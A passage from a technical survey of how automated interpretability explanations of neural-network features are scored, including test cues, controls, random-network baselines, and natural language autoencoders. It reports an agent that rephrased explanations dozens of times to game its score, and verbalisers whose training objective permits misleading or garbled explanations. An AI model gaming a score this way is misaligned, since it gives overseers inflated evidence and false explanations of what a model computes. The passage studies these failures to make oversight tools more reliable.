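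The score would be easy to inflate by altering features more strongly. A network that someone pushes hard enough will repeat one word whatever the prompt, and almost any feature then has an effect that is easy to name. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at equal strength, which they define as

$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{normal}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{altered}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

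The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, here the network's next-token probabilities before and after the change. It is 0 if the change has no effect. For each feature, a search adjusts the added amount until the divergence is within about 10% of a chosen value.

Two controls tested whether the scorer gave high scores to any altered text. In one, the researchers shuffled the explanations so that each feature had another feature's explanation. In the other, they replaced the trained sparse autoencoder with a random one, whose 131,072 directions were unrelated to the network's training. Real features with their own explanations scored higher than either control, especially when the intervention was strong. Scores for real features also rose towards the end of the network, as expected near the output, while the effects of random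 features remained uninterpretable even there.

The method can explain features that the predictive scores miss. One feature in the language model Gemma 2 9B makes words related to reputation more likely. It fires wherever such a word is likely to come next, which can happen in many kinds of text. Its detection score is only 0.6, compared with a typical 0.51 for randomly assigned explanations. A pipeline that discarded low-scoring explanations would probably list this feature as uninterpretable.

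Across the features tested at the same layer, fuzzing and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation. Each feature had two explanations, one written from its inputs and scored by fuzzing, the other written from its effects and scored by intervention. The correlation is therefore better evidence that some features have simple inputs and others have simple effects, and it does not show that explanations which predict firing well tend to fail causally.

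### Describing features by their output

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of giving an interpreter its evidence. MaxAct, the usual way, shows the interpreter the texts that activate a feature most. VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction once by the matrix that the network uses to turn activations into words, then shows the interpreter the words at the top and bottom of the resulting list. TokenChange, the only one of the three that intervenes on the network, runs it on 32 random snippets with the feature held at a high value and lists the words whose scores change most.

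The researchers tested each description against the feature's inputs and its effect on outputs. The input test was a form of generation scoring with five sentences written to activate the feature and five written not to. A description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. For the output test, the subject network continued prompts such as "I think" while the researchers amplified the feature. They repeated this with two other features chosen at random. A judge model, GPT-4o mini, then read the description and picked which of the three sets of texts it matched, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

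MaxAct generally scored higher on inputs, and the two output-centred methods scored higher on outputs, often by large margins. The same split appeared with Transluce's descriptions, including the one that omits John. Combining the evidence worked best on both tests, except that nothing scored higher than Transluce's descriptions on inputs, probably because Transluce had selected them for that. For one feature, the inputs were competitive business and financial text and the output was words about war. Neither is a good description alone, but together they suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

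Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared MaxAct (input) and VocabProj (output) descriptions by hand for 100 features, using descriptions that had passed both tests. The two were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% they covered different aspects that made sense together, in another 23% the output description was a broader version of the input one, and in 13% they had no clear relation. A checker who sees only one description cannot tell which of these cases applies.

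Output descriptions can also help find inputs that activate a feature. The group took 1,850 features listed as "dead", meaning that no text in the dataset had activated them, and built prompts from the words each feature affected. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the network's running total and 9% of those in its neuron layers. The usual input-based pipeline could not have explained any of them.

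The judge's task was fairly easy, though, because two random features are easy to rule out, just as random texts are in detection. A pass therefore doesn't show that a description is precise. Even so, scores for features in neuron layers reached only about 45–50%, compared with about 66% for features in the running total. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the output test fairly noisy. Their methods also work poorly for features that are not naturally expressed in words, such as one that tracks a token's position, and they did not separate words a feature promotes from words it suppresses.

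### When the change misleads

An intervention can put a network into a state that no text would produce. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test holds a feature at a high value on every token, whereas features are normally off on most tokens. The effect on the output is real, but it may be a poor guide to what the feature normally does.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applies it. An explanation of what a direction does could therefore be right at one strength and wrong at another. He also trained two vectors that each steer for their own task but, added together, steer for an unrelated one. Hewitt looked for vectors that behave this way, so we can't tell from his results how common they are among features found by other means. The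 results are still a good reason to repeat an intervention at several strengths, including those that occur on real text. Fixing the Kullback–Leibler divergence makes features comparable but does not keep their activations within the normal range.

Swapping activations between runs, as in the test with years, avoids part of this problem because each inserted value occurred on some input. But it can mislead in a different way, by activating a pathway that the network never normally uses. Suppose a network answers "ship" when $p + 2d$ is positive and "cooking" when it is negative. Unit $p$ is 1 on ship texts and −1 on cooking texts, and unit $d$ is 0 on every real text. A third unit, $u$, always has the same value as $p$, but the rest of the network doesn't use it.

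A researcher who doesn't know this might study the direction that combines $u$ and $d$ in equal parts. On a cooking text, $(u, d)$ is (−1, 0), and on a ship text, (1, 0). Replacing the cooking text's value along this direction with the ship text's gives (0, 1). The network now computes −1 + 2 = 1 and answers "ship". The direction passes the test perfectly because it tracks the topic and controls the answer, but it plays no part in how the network decides on any real text. Changing $u$ and $d$ one at a time, within the values they normally take, would reveal the mistake, because neither change affects the answer.

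Real networks seem to contain unused connections. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that parts which never interact on real data can still have large weights between them, from which a reader could infer a function that isn't there. Anthropic researchers had earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused across millions of tokens. That work was about reading weights, so it doesn't measure how often an intervention activates such a connection.

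The opposite error also happens. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so switching off one neuron may do nothing even if it normally contributes. The choice of text also matters, because switching a neuron off where it fires weakly hardly tests the explanation. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

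Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "significant" brain activity because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. Paulo and colleagues' random autoencoder guards against a related mistake, but they applied it to a trained network, so running the whole pipeline on an untrained network is a separate control.

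### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a clean causal test may not single out one explanation. For example, a network that detects whether exactly one of two switches is on might compute "either, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These two procedures always give the same answer, and causal tests on the network's internal parts are supposed to show which one it uses.

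In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues tested this on networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour with no errors, and a single circuit had more than one valid interpretation. They also started from candidate procedures and looked for matches in the network. Several procedures passed the swapping test perfectly, and a single procedure matched several places in the network equally well.

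*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) extends the question from these small networks, which might be a special case, to pretrained language models from three families. For natural-language questions, it tested every subset of the group of neurons that a study would normally report. Alternative groups were common when the model had low confidence in its answer and less common when it had high confidence. This is somewhat reassuring for clear-cut behaviour, but because the search covered only subsets of one group, it could have missed alternatives elsewhere in the network.

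The circuit a researcher finds also depends on the method of analysis. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven choices that a researcher could reasonably make either way, and finds that the evidence for a circuit does not hold up when those choices change. Its circuits also behaved differently when tested, so they were not interchangeable versions of the same mechanism. Even before choosing a method, a researcher chooses what form an explanation should take. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that some early researchers described networks as machines moving between a fixed set of states, with no circuits involved.

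Passing a causal test is weaker evidence for a circuit if the interpreter chose the test's settings. The interpreter could try many analyses and report only the one that supports its preferred explanation, and every number in its report would still be correct. The checker can fix the settings in advance, or ask how many other circuits would have passed.

### Judging whether the output fits

A weaker checker can do most of an intervention without understanding the explanation. It needs only access to the weights and some computing power to alter a feature, run the network twice and measure how far the outputs diverge. The difficult step is deciding at the end whether the changed output matches the explanation.

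Paulo and colleagues see an advantage here over predictive scoring. To predict when a feature fires, a scorer has to approximate everything the subject network computed up to that point, which may be very hard if the network is highly capable. The feature's effect might still be simple. Their scorer, the small model Llama 3.1 8B, could detect an increase in words about reputation without approximating the computation that produced them.

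This works for effects that are visible in a few words. Eight tokens are enough to show more numbers or more female pronouns, but not a change in how a network plans a proof or decides what to tell a user. Longer outputs would show more, but the scorer would then need to follow the proof, and a scorer that can't might accept a false explanation because the text looks about right.

Vague wording makes the judgement harder still. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of GPT-4's explanations, and asked whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. A judge that reads the phrase broadly will find a match in many more outputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium, because a program makes definite predictions. People would need training to read such programs,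 and one written by a much more capable interpreter could be as hard to follow as the network itself.

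## How much of a score comes from the test itself

In automated interpretability, the layout of the test items can reveal which ones activate a feature. A scorer can then get them right without reading the explanation, just as a student who notices that the longest option is usually correct can pass a multiple-choice exam without knowing the subject. A high score in that case is no evidence that the explanation is true.

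### Two controls

An *explanation-free baseline* is the score reachable on the same test without reading the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) measures it with simple rules that ignore both the explanation and the words of the text. The rules use only how the test is built: a token's position, which tokens are marked, or which text in the file a token belongs to.

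The *shuffled-explanation control* gives the scorer explanations of other features and keeps everything else the same. A scorer that relies on the explanation should then do badly.

Chen counts a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best explanation-free rule on the same items and falls to that rule's level or below when the scorer gets a shuffled explanation. Each check can catch something the other misses. Suppose a scorer always predicts that unusual words will activate the feature. It might beat every rule that ignores the words, but it would do equally well with shuffled explanations. Another scorer might do worse with shuffled explanations, which shows that it uses them, and still score below a rule that looks only at marks and needs no explanation. That low score wouldn't show that the explanation is wrong.

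### A rule that checks one token

The website Neuronpedia hosts features of open models, with explanations and stored scoring runs. Chen took 500 random features of GPT-2 small and 1,001 of their fuzzing runs, in which a model judged whether the marked tokens in a text fitted the explanation. The scorers, nearly always Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B, averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.838. Classifying the marked tokens as fitting whenever the centre token was marked gave 0.979.

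The rule works because of how the pipeline builds its examples:

1. For an activating example, it keeps 17 tokens around the strongest activation. The peak is on the ninth token, the centre, in 91.3% of cases.
2. It marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 of the example's maximum, which always includes the peak.
3. A non-activating example has no peak, so the pipeline picks positions to mark with a random-number generator. It resets the generator to the same starting value each time, so the marks fall in the same places in each of a feature's non-activating examples, and almost never on the centre.

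The number of marks also helps distinguish activating examples from the others. Activating examples have 1.9 marks on average and the others have 3.6, and a rule that only counts marks scored 0.969.

The stored runs don't include the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If the marks on non-activating examples were in truly random places, the centre rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the models would no longer be statistically clear. The counting rule doesn't depend on where those marks fall, so its result is the safer of the two.

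Chen also gives a limit on what any rule of this kind can score:

$$\mathrm{BA}(g)\;\le\;\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\mathrm{TV}(P_+,P_-)\big)$$

Here $g$ is a rule that uses only the marks, BA is its balanced accuracy, and $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the distributions of marks on activating and non-activating examples. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The more the marks differ between the two kinds of example, the higher the balanced accuracy a rule can reach from the marks alone.

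Suppose the centre token has a mark in 97% of activating examples and 1% of the others. For a rule that checks only the centre, TV is 0.96, so the highest possible score is 0.98. Labelling an example as activating whenever its centre token is marked achieves exactly that score. If the marks have the same distribution in both groups, every rule that uses only the marks scores 0.5, the same as guessing. A test designer can arrange this by copying the marks for each non-activating example from a randomly chosen activating one. Chen derived this remedy but did not build such a test.

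The limit is less useful for checking a small test that has already been run. If a feature has 25 examples and nearly every one has a different pattern of marks, the measured TV for whole patterns will be close to 1 and the limit will rule out almost nothing. A checker would have to apply the limit to something simpler, such as the number of marks.

### Other pipelines, other cues

Removing one cue from a test can leave another in place. Neuronpedia's newer runs on the model Gemma 2 2B use windows of 127 tokens in which the peak can fall anywhere, and the centre rule's score drops to 0.552. The counting rule still scores 0.981, against 0.794 for the models, though this result comes from only 12 features. EleutherAI's current code always marks the 25th of the 32 tokens in a non-activating example, so a rule that classifies an example as activating unless that token is marked scores 0.978.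 Chen also found that the interpreter had already seen 10 of the 50 activating examples in each feature's test.

Simulation test sets contain their own cue, because they mix texts that strongly activate a neuron with random ones. OpenAI's 2023 release lists each neuron's five strongest texts first. On 400 of these neurons, predicting 1 for every token in the first five texts and 0 elsewhere gives an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations. GPT-4 never saw the order of the texts, so it can't have used this rule. But a score below 0.227 on this data doesn't show that a scorer can pick out the right tokens.

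To separate the two skills, Chen splits the simulation score into two terms:

$$r = \sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat{\eta}^2)}\;r_w + \eta\hat{\eta}\,r_b$$

The correlation within texts is $r_w$, and the correlation between the texts' average real and predicted activations is $r_b$. The shares of variance that lie between texts are $\eta^2$ for the real activations and $\hat{\eta}^2$ for the predicted ones. If a prediction gives every token in a text the same value, only the second term contributes to its score. GPT-4's $r_w$ was 0.143, so it had some skill at picking out tokens within a text, which can't be inferred from the overall score.

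Chen then built a cleaner test by cutting 64-token windows from ordinary web text, with the peak at a random place in each activating window. Always betting on the same position now scored only 0.015, even when the best position was chosen in hindsight. The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed list of answers. Across 49 features, Jev scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and 0.285 of the 0.331 came from the within-text term. This is good evidence that Jev used the explanations and that they contained information about when the features fire.

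Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, scored 0.194 on the same windows and 0.019 when the explanations were shuffled. It also beat the baseline that uses the best single position shared across features. It did not clearly beat a harder baseline, which scored 0.171 by using the real activations to pick the best position for each feature.

### Whether scorers used the cue

The presence of a cue in the data does not show that the scorers relied on it. Chen looked for fuzzing items on which the centre rule gives the wrong answer and found 16 for each of three scorers. Eleven were activating examples with no mark on the centre, and the scorers correctly accepted 9, 9 and 10 of them. The other five were non-activating examples with a marked centre, and all three scorers correctly rejected every one. So the scorers rarely followed the centre cue, although 16 items is a small sample. It is less clear whether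 they used the counting cue. They did somewhat better on features where the counting rule also did better, but this could be because some features fire more sharply than others.

The cue could also do harm by changing which features look most interpretable. Chen specified a test for this in advance, comparing Jev's scores for 49 features on Neuronpedia's snippets and on the natural windows. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.732. The snippet scores had a lower correlation with the centre rule's scores, 0.512, so the test did not show that the cue had reordered the features. But the test could have missed a moderate effect, because on artificial rankings it began to detect harm only when the cropping had a weight of about 0.6.

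Jev's average score did fall, from 0.478 on the snippets to 0.331 on the natural windows, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower. The windows were also longer and contained a different mix of texts, so the cue may account for only part of the drop. Still, a checker who accepts every explanation above 0.4 would accept far more of them on the snippets than on the natural windows.

The risk is greater if developers train a scorer on such data. Chen trained a small model on the snippets, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as much. On the natural windows, the model trained with explanations scored only 0.193.

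### Scores that move with the settings

Even a test with no obvious cue involves many choices. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) changed four of them one at a time: the body of text, the random draw of examples, the interpreter and the wording of the explanation. They used two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and kept the same scorer throughout.

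Their main measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The first variance is between features, and the second is within one feature across settings. An ICC of 1 means that changing the setting never changes a feature's score. An ICC near 0 means that a feature's score under one setting is almost useless for predicting its score under another. Estimates can also be slightly negative. Van der Ben and colleagues treat an ICC below 0.5 as poor. The table gives their results, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

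| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Interpreter | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Detection is the steadiest test overall. Fuzzing is poor in every row, even the one where only the wording changes, though it agreed best with human ratings in EleutherAI's work. For simulation on Pythia, the draw of examples accounts for 59% of the variation in scores, and the type of sparse autoencoder for less than 7%. Researchers often use these scores to decide which type of autoencoder is better, but a single run with a single draw is weak support for that choice.

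Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four bodies of text, but the stable mean hid changes in which features scored highest. When the draw changed, the ten features with the highest detection scores were about as likely to reappear in the new top ten as features picked at random. Two random lists of ten from 250 features share an average of 0.4 features.

Some of the change in scores may be legitimate. A feature for programming terms should score differently on Wikipedia and on computer code, although scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text. Each new draw also gave the interpreter different examples, so it wrote a new explanation, which could have been better or worse. Automatic similarity measures rated the explanations as much alike, but similar explanations can still differ in an important detail. Chen kept each explanation fixed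 and found much steadier rankings, with an estimated reliability of around 0.9 for each set of texts. Rewriting the explanations may therefore have caused much of the instability, but the two studies also used different models and scorers.

Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether scores are consistent, but consistent scores can still be wrong. A test with the centre-token cue, for example, could give very consistent scores.

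### Good scores for random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran the whole pipeline on networks that had learned nothing, the situation Méloux and colleagues warned about. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations, and had Llama 3.1 70B explain the features and score the explanations. For the largest model, which has 6.9 billion weights, the fuzzing scores for the random and trained versions overlapped.

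The pipeline doesn't give high scores to everything. As a control, the researchers replaced each word fed to a trained model with fresh random numbers, which differed even when a word was repeated, and scores fell to near chance. A random network with normal inputs still gets the same numbers each time a word appears, and enough of that pattern remains after the random layers for a sparse autoencoder to find features that respond to single words.

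One such feature, in a network with random layers, had "small" as the active word in all its listed top examples. The interpreter's explanation began "Adjectives describing size", which is too broad but would do well on a test with random negatives. An explanation such as "the word 'small'" would correctly describe when the feature fires, even though the network is random. Explanations with high scores may therefore be true, but a high average is not evidence that the network has learned the concepts in them or computes anything with those concepts.

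Heap and colleagues do not conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained networks. They measured how widely each feature's activation spread across different words. In trained networks the spread increased in later layers, and some features with a wide spread still had high scores. Features of random networks mostly activated on one or a few words. The gap in scores between trained and random versions was also larger in small models. The paper's first version was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The new title emphasizes the metrics, where the evidence is stronger.

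Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, restricted the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. They kept each feature's direction close to a random starting point, and the explanations still averaged 0.88 on a detection test, against 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. However, the restriction was fairly loose, since it required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 and so allowed up to 36% of a direction's squared length to come from training. When they randomly set and froze the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. They present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not of sparse autoencoders as such.

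A related control applies to models that describe a network's whole activation in words. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks these descriptions added nothing the describing model couldn't get from the original text.

### Eighty features with a known answer

A test can also lack the information needed to tell a true explanation from a false one. Suppose a feature fires strongly on texts about hurricanes, weakly on texts about drizzle and not at all on other texts. A false explanation that says it fires weakly on hurricanes and strongly on drizzle gets the same detection score as the true one, because both give the same yes-or-no answer for every text.

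Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, built 80 artificial features. For each feature, a program assigned high, middle and zero activation to different scenes, so the correct explanation was fixed before any model scored it. They paired each correct explanation with a false one of similar length that swapped the high and middle scenes. Their method, DAME, shows a model one text from each level and asks it to rank all three using only the explanation. DAME gave the correct explanation the higher score for all 80 features. Predicting activations on a scale did so for 67, and the yes-or-no and fuzzing-style methods did so for at most 22.

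A method that cannot tell the two explanations apart should mostly produce ties and score about 50%, since each tie counts as half a success. The fuzzing-style method scored only about 24%, so it must have preferred the false explanation more often than the true one. Zhang and Wang adapted this method from fuzzing themselves, and standard fuzzing might do better. They also designed the test around the distinction that DAME measures. The result is strong evidence that yes-or-no tests miss errors about strength, but it doesn't show that DAME is better at catching other errors, such as a wrong claim about what a feature causes.

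### Controls that need no understanding

A checker can ask for all of the following checks without understanding any of the explanations. The checks test the scoring, so a deliberately false explanation that predicts activations well could still pass.

- **An explanation-free baseline.** Report the best simple rule's score on the same items, with the rules chosen before anyone sees the results.
- **Shuffled explanations.** Score each feature again with another feature's explanation.
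- **Neutral layout.** Cut texts at random positions, and give activating and non-activating examples the same pattern of marks.
- **Fresh test texts.** Compare the interpreter's examples with the test items and remove any that appear in both.
- **Repeated draws.** Van der Ben and colleagues suggest requiring an ICC of at least 0.5, and at least twice the overlap between lists of top features that chance would give.
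- **A random network.** Run the same pipeline on a copy of the subject network with random weights, and report both averages.
- **Planted errors.** Mix in explanations with one detail reversed, on artificial features whose true explanation is known, and count how often the false version scores as high as the true one.

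## How interpreters come to fit the score

A test whose items contain no cues can still give inflated scores if developers also use it to choose explanations or to train the interpreter. *Overfitting a score* means raising it through properties of the test rather than through a truer explanation. The texts may have such a property, for example if the sample happens to include no bus stops. The scorer may also have one, for example if it is a language model that applies short rules more reliably than long ones.

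An interpreter can come to fit the score in three ways, none of which requires deliberate deception. Developers can have the interpreter write many explanations of a feature and keep the one that scores best. They can build an agent that receives its score, revises the explanation and tries again. Or they can train the interpreter by reinforcement learning, which changes its weights so that it writes more explanations like those that scored well. Training therefore affects every later explanation, whereas selection and revision affect one at a time.

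### Picking the best of many phrasings

Ten phrasings of an explanation might be equally good, each leading a scorer to sort 80% of texts correctly in the long run. On a test of 100 texts, each score would have a standard error of about 4 points, since √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04. The highest of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the top phrasing would score about 86%. With fifty phrasings, the top one would score about 89%. On new texts, either would average 80%. Real phrasings gain less because the scorer uses each one to sort the same texts and makes many of the same mistakes.

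If the phrasings do differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. When quality and luck both follow normal distributions, the part that should survive on fresh texts is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{quality}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{quality}}+\sigma^2_{\text{luck}}}$$

where each variance is taken across the phrasings. If the two are equal, a winner that is six points above the average can expect to keep three of them.

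Fresh texts do not remove the advantage of a phrasing that merely suits the scorer. Only a different scorer could expose that.

### An agent that sees its score

Delphi, EleutherAI's software for detection and fuzzing, is the standard pipeline for explaining features, and writes each explanation in a single attempt. Parkhamchuk and Payne (2026) tried to improve on it. They first checked by hand its explanations of 50 features of the language model Gemma 2 2B, and judged that 19 failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described a feature's inputs when the feature was about the next word, three were unclear or too long, and two were wrong. One of the wrong explanations was "short substrings", for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u".

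They then built an agent with the tools researchers have on Neuronpedia. It could look up texts from the feature's whole range of activations, write new texts to test a hypothesis, strengthen the feature to see how the output changed, and score its current explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, both wrote and scored the explanations. Interpretability experts also wrote their own explanations of the same 27 features. The table gives the average scores. The embedding test uses a model to turn texts into lists of numbers and measures how similar the texts are in meaning.

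| Who wrote the explanation | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The experts scored best on only one feature, while the agent and Delphi each scored best on 13. Yet the experts had aimed for more complete explanations. In a sentence or two, they tried to cover most of a feature's activations, allow for edge cases, set clear limits and describe any effect on the output.

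According to its records, the agent tested four theories about one feature in five rounds, then rephrased its explanation 45 times in a row, seeking a 2% improvement in its score, without investigating further. On a test of 100 texts, two points would be half the standard error calculated above. The agent also rarely tried strengthening a feature, because evidence about outputs doesn't raise a detection or fuzzing score. In several runs, it found a correct explanation and then revised it into a worse one.

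As Parkhamchuk and Payne adjusted the agent's instructions, its explanations became more like Delphi's. In the end, a simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both the agent and Delphi. Parkhamchuk and Payne write that everything they tried "converged toward gaming the scoring method rather than producing better explanations".

### Why accurate qualifications cost points

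One of the 27 features activates on phrases like "so far". Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The human explanation, which also covered "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase activates the feature, scored 59%.

Adding a true qualification to an explanation can easily lower its score. Suppose the qualification covers cases that the shorter explanation misses, and these make up a share $q$ of the activating texts. Covering them raises balanced accuracy by at most $q/2$. If the longer wording also makes the scorer misjudge an extra share $e$ of both the activating and the non-activating texts, balanced accuracy falls by $e$. The qualification therefore raises the score only if $q > 2e$. With 3% more errors, it has to cover more than 6% of the activating texts, and rare cases seldom make up that much of a test. An agent that revises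 for the score will therefore tend to leave out qualifications about rare cases.

Parkhamchuk and Payne's own account is similar. A feature's strongest activations often suggest a clean pattern, but the weaker ones, which make up more than 98% of the total, are much noisier. An expert who accounts for them writes a more accurate explanation with more conditions, and the scorer makes mistakes applying those conditions.

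A fall from 97.5% to 59% is too big to come from a few extra errors, so the scorer must have misjudged many texts that the human explanation covered or clearly excluded. It may have accepted any text containing one of the listed words, which included "to".

For another feature, a human explanation about grammatical words in nonstandard uses did well in manual tests but scored 30.5% on detection. That is far below chance, which again suggests a systematic misreading and not just confusion. A third human explanation correctly described a feature's effect, which was to anticipate words about applications, but it scored 55%, against 85.5% for Delphi's description of the inputs. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they looked at are of this kind, and that every automated method explains them wrongly.

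The embedding scores support the view that the scorer was the main problem. On that test, where no scorer has to apply the explanation as a rule, the experts were only 1.6 points behind. But the test may not be sensitive enough to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Also, no independent judge confirmed that the human explanations were better. Parkhamchuk and Payne set the criteria themselves, and the experts wrote their explanations to meet them.

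### The features may be at fault

Parkhamchuk and Payne also offer a different reading, in which the sparse autoencoder's features limit how well any explanation can score. An autoencoder may split one concept among several features, or a general feature may fail to fire where a more specific one fires instead. No short sentence would then cover everything a feature does. They grouped the 27 features by the share of each feature's total activation that comes from its most common token. The best score by any method averaged 91.6% for the five features where this share was at least half, and 76.7% for the five where it was under a tenth. They call this weak evidence, which is fair with groups of five.

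*Multi-shot AutoInterp* offers the more optimistic hypothesis that some features seem uninterpretable only because earlier studies asked for an explanation in one attempt, with no chance to experiment. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent could experiment and still did no better than Delphi. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because a scorer that penalises qualifications would also hide the benefit of experiments that show which qualifications an explanation needs.

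Poor features are a better explanation for the ceiling on scores than for the experts' low scores. A bad feature should lower everyone's score, but on the five features dominated by one token, where a short explanation should be enough, the experts averaged 70.0% and the agent 91.6%. An obvious next experiment would be to give the same human explanations to a more capable scorer. If the human explanations' scores rose sharply and Delphi's did not, the features could not be the main cause of the gap.

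### Training an interpreter on reconstruction

Reinforcement learning applies the same pressure to the interpreter's weights. *Self-CTRL* (2026) has language models explain their own behaviour, and scores each explanation by how well an outside simulator can use it to predict what the model will do. *RewardExplainer* (2026) explains reward models, which rate other models' answers during training. It tests its explanations by intervention and trains the interpreter on the results. In both cases, training raises the score that would normally serve as evidence of success.

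The natural language autoencoder is the best-studied case. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced it at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model, the verbaliser, puts an activation into words, and another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the words alone. The activation is the whole list of numbers from one layer of the subject network at one token, so the explanation is about everything the network represents at that point rather than a single feature.

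1. The researchers run the subject network on a text, record the activation at one token and scale it to length 1.
2. The verbaliser, which has the same architecture as the subject network, receives the activation in place of one token of its prompt. It writes a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor, a similar network cut off at the layer that the activation came from, reads the paragraphs and outputs an estimate of the activation.
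4. Training moves the reconstructor's estimate closer to the real activation. At the same time, reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for paragraphs that led to a small error.

If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the explanation and $\hat{h}(z)$ the estimate, training minimises the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}(z)\|^2$$

and the researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

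$$\text{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

A verbaliser that starts as a plain copy of the subject network writes nonsense, because it has never had an activation in its prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give both models a warm start. They prompt Claude Opus 4.5 to read a text and describe what a language model would be thinking about at its last word, then train the verbaliser to produce these descriptions and the reconstructor to recover activations from them. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

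### Why the objective does not demand truth

In detection, the scorer is an ordinary language model that reads words in their usual sense. The reconstructor is also a scorer, but it learns alongside the interpreter and can adapt to whatever the interpreter writes. In the toy network with ship, cooking and law texts, a verbaliser could write "law" for every cooking activation and "cooking" for every law activation. The reconstructor would learn to turn "law" into (−1, 1.7), and the reconstruction would be perfect. Any consistent swap of word meanings leaves the reconstruction error unchanged.

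Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in their objective requires an explanation to be readable or even related to the activation's content. The warm start and a penalty for moving too far from it keep the words close to their normal meanings. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs produced garbled text while the FVE went up.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, frame the problem as the difference between identifying an activation and describing it. A library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an example from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar system whose explanations identified the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. He took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip worked,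 not that the descriptions were good. Simple linear classifiers were better at sorting the same activations.

### Evidence that the explanations inform

The objective permits false explanations, but the explanations could still be informative in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on three Claude models, using five tasks where they knew what an activation should contain. Scores improved on all the tasks during training, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the verbaliser for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86% on a classification task.

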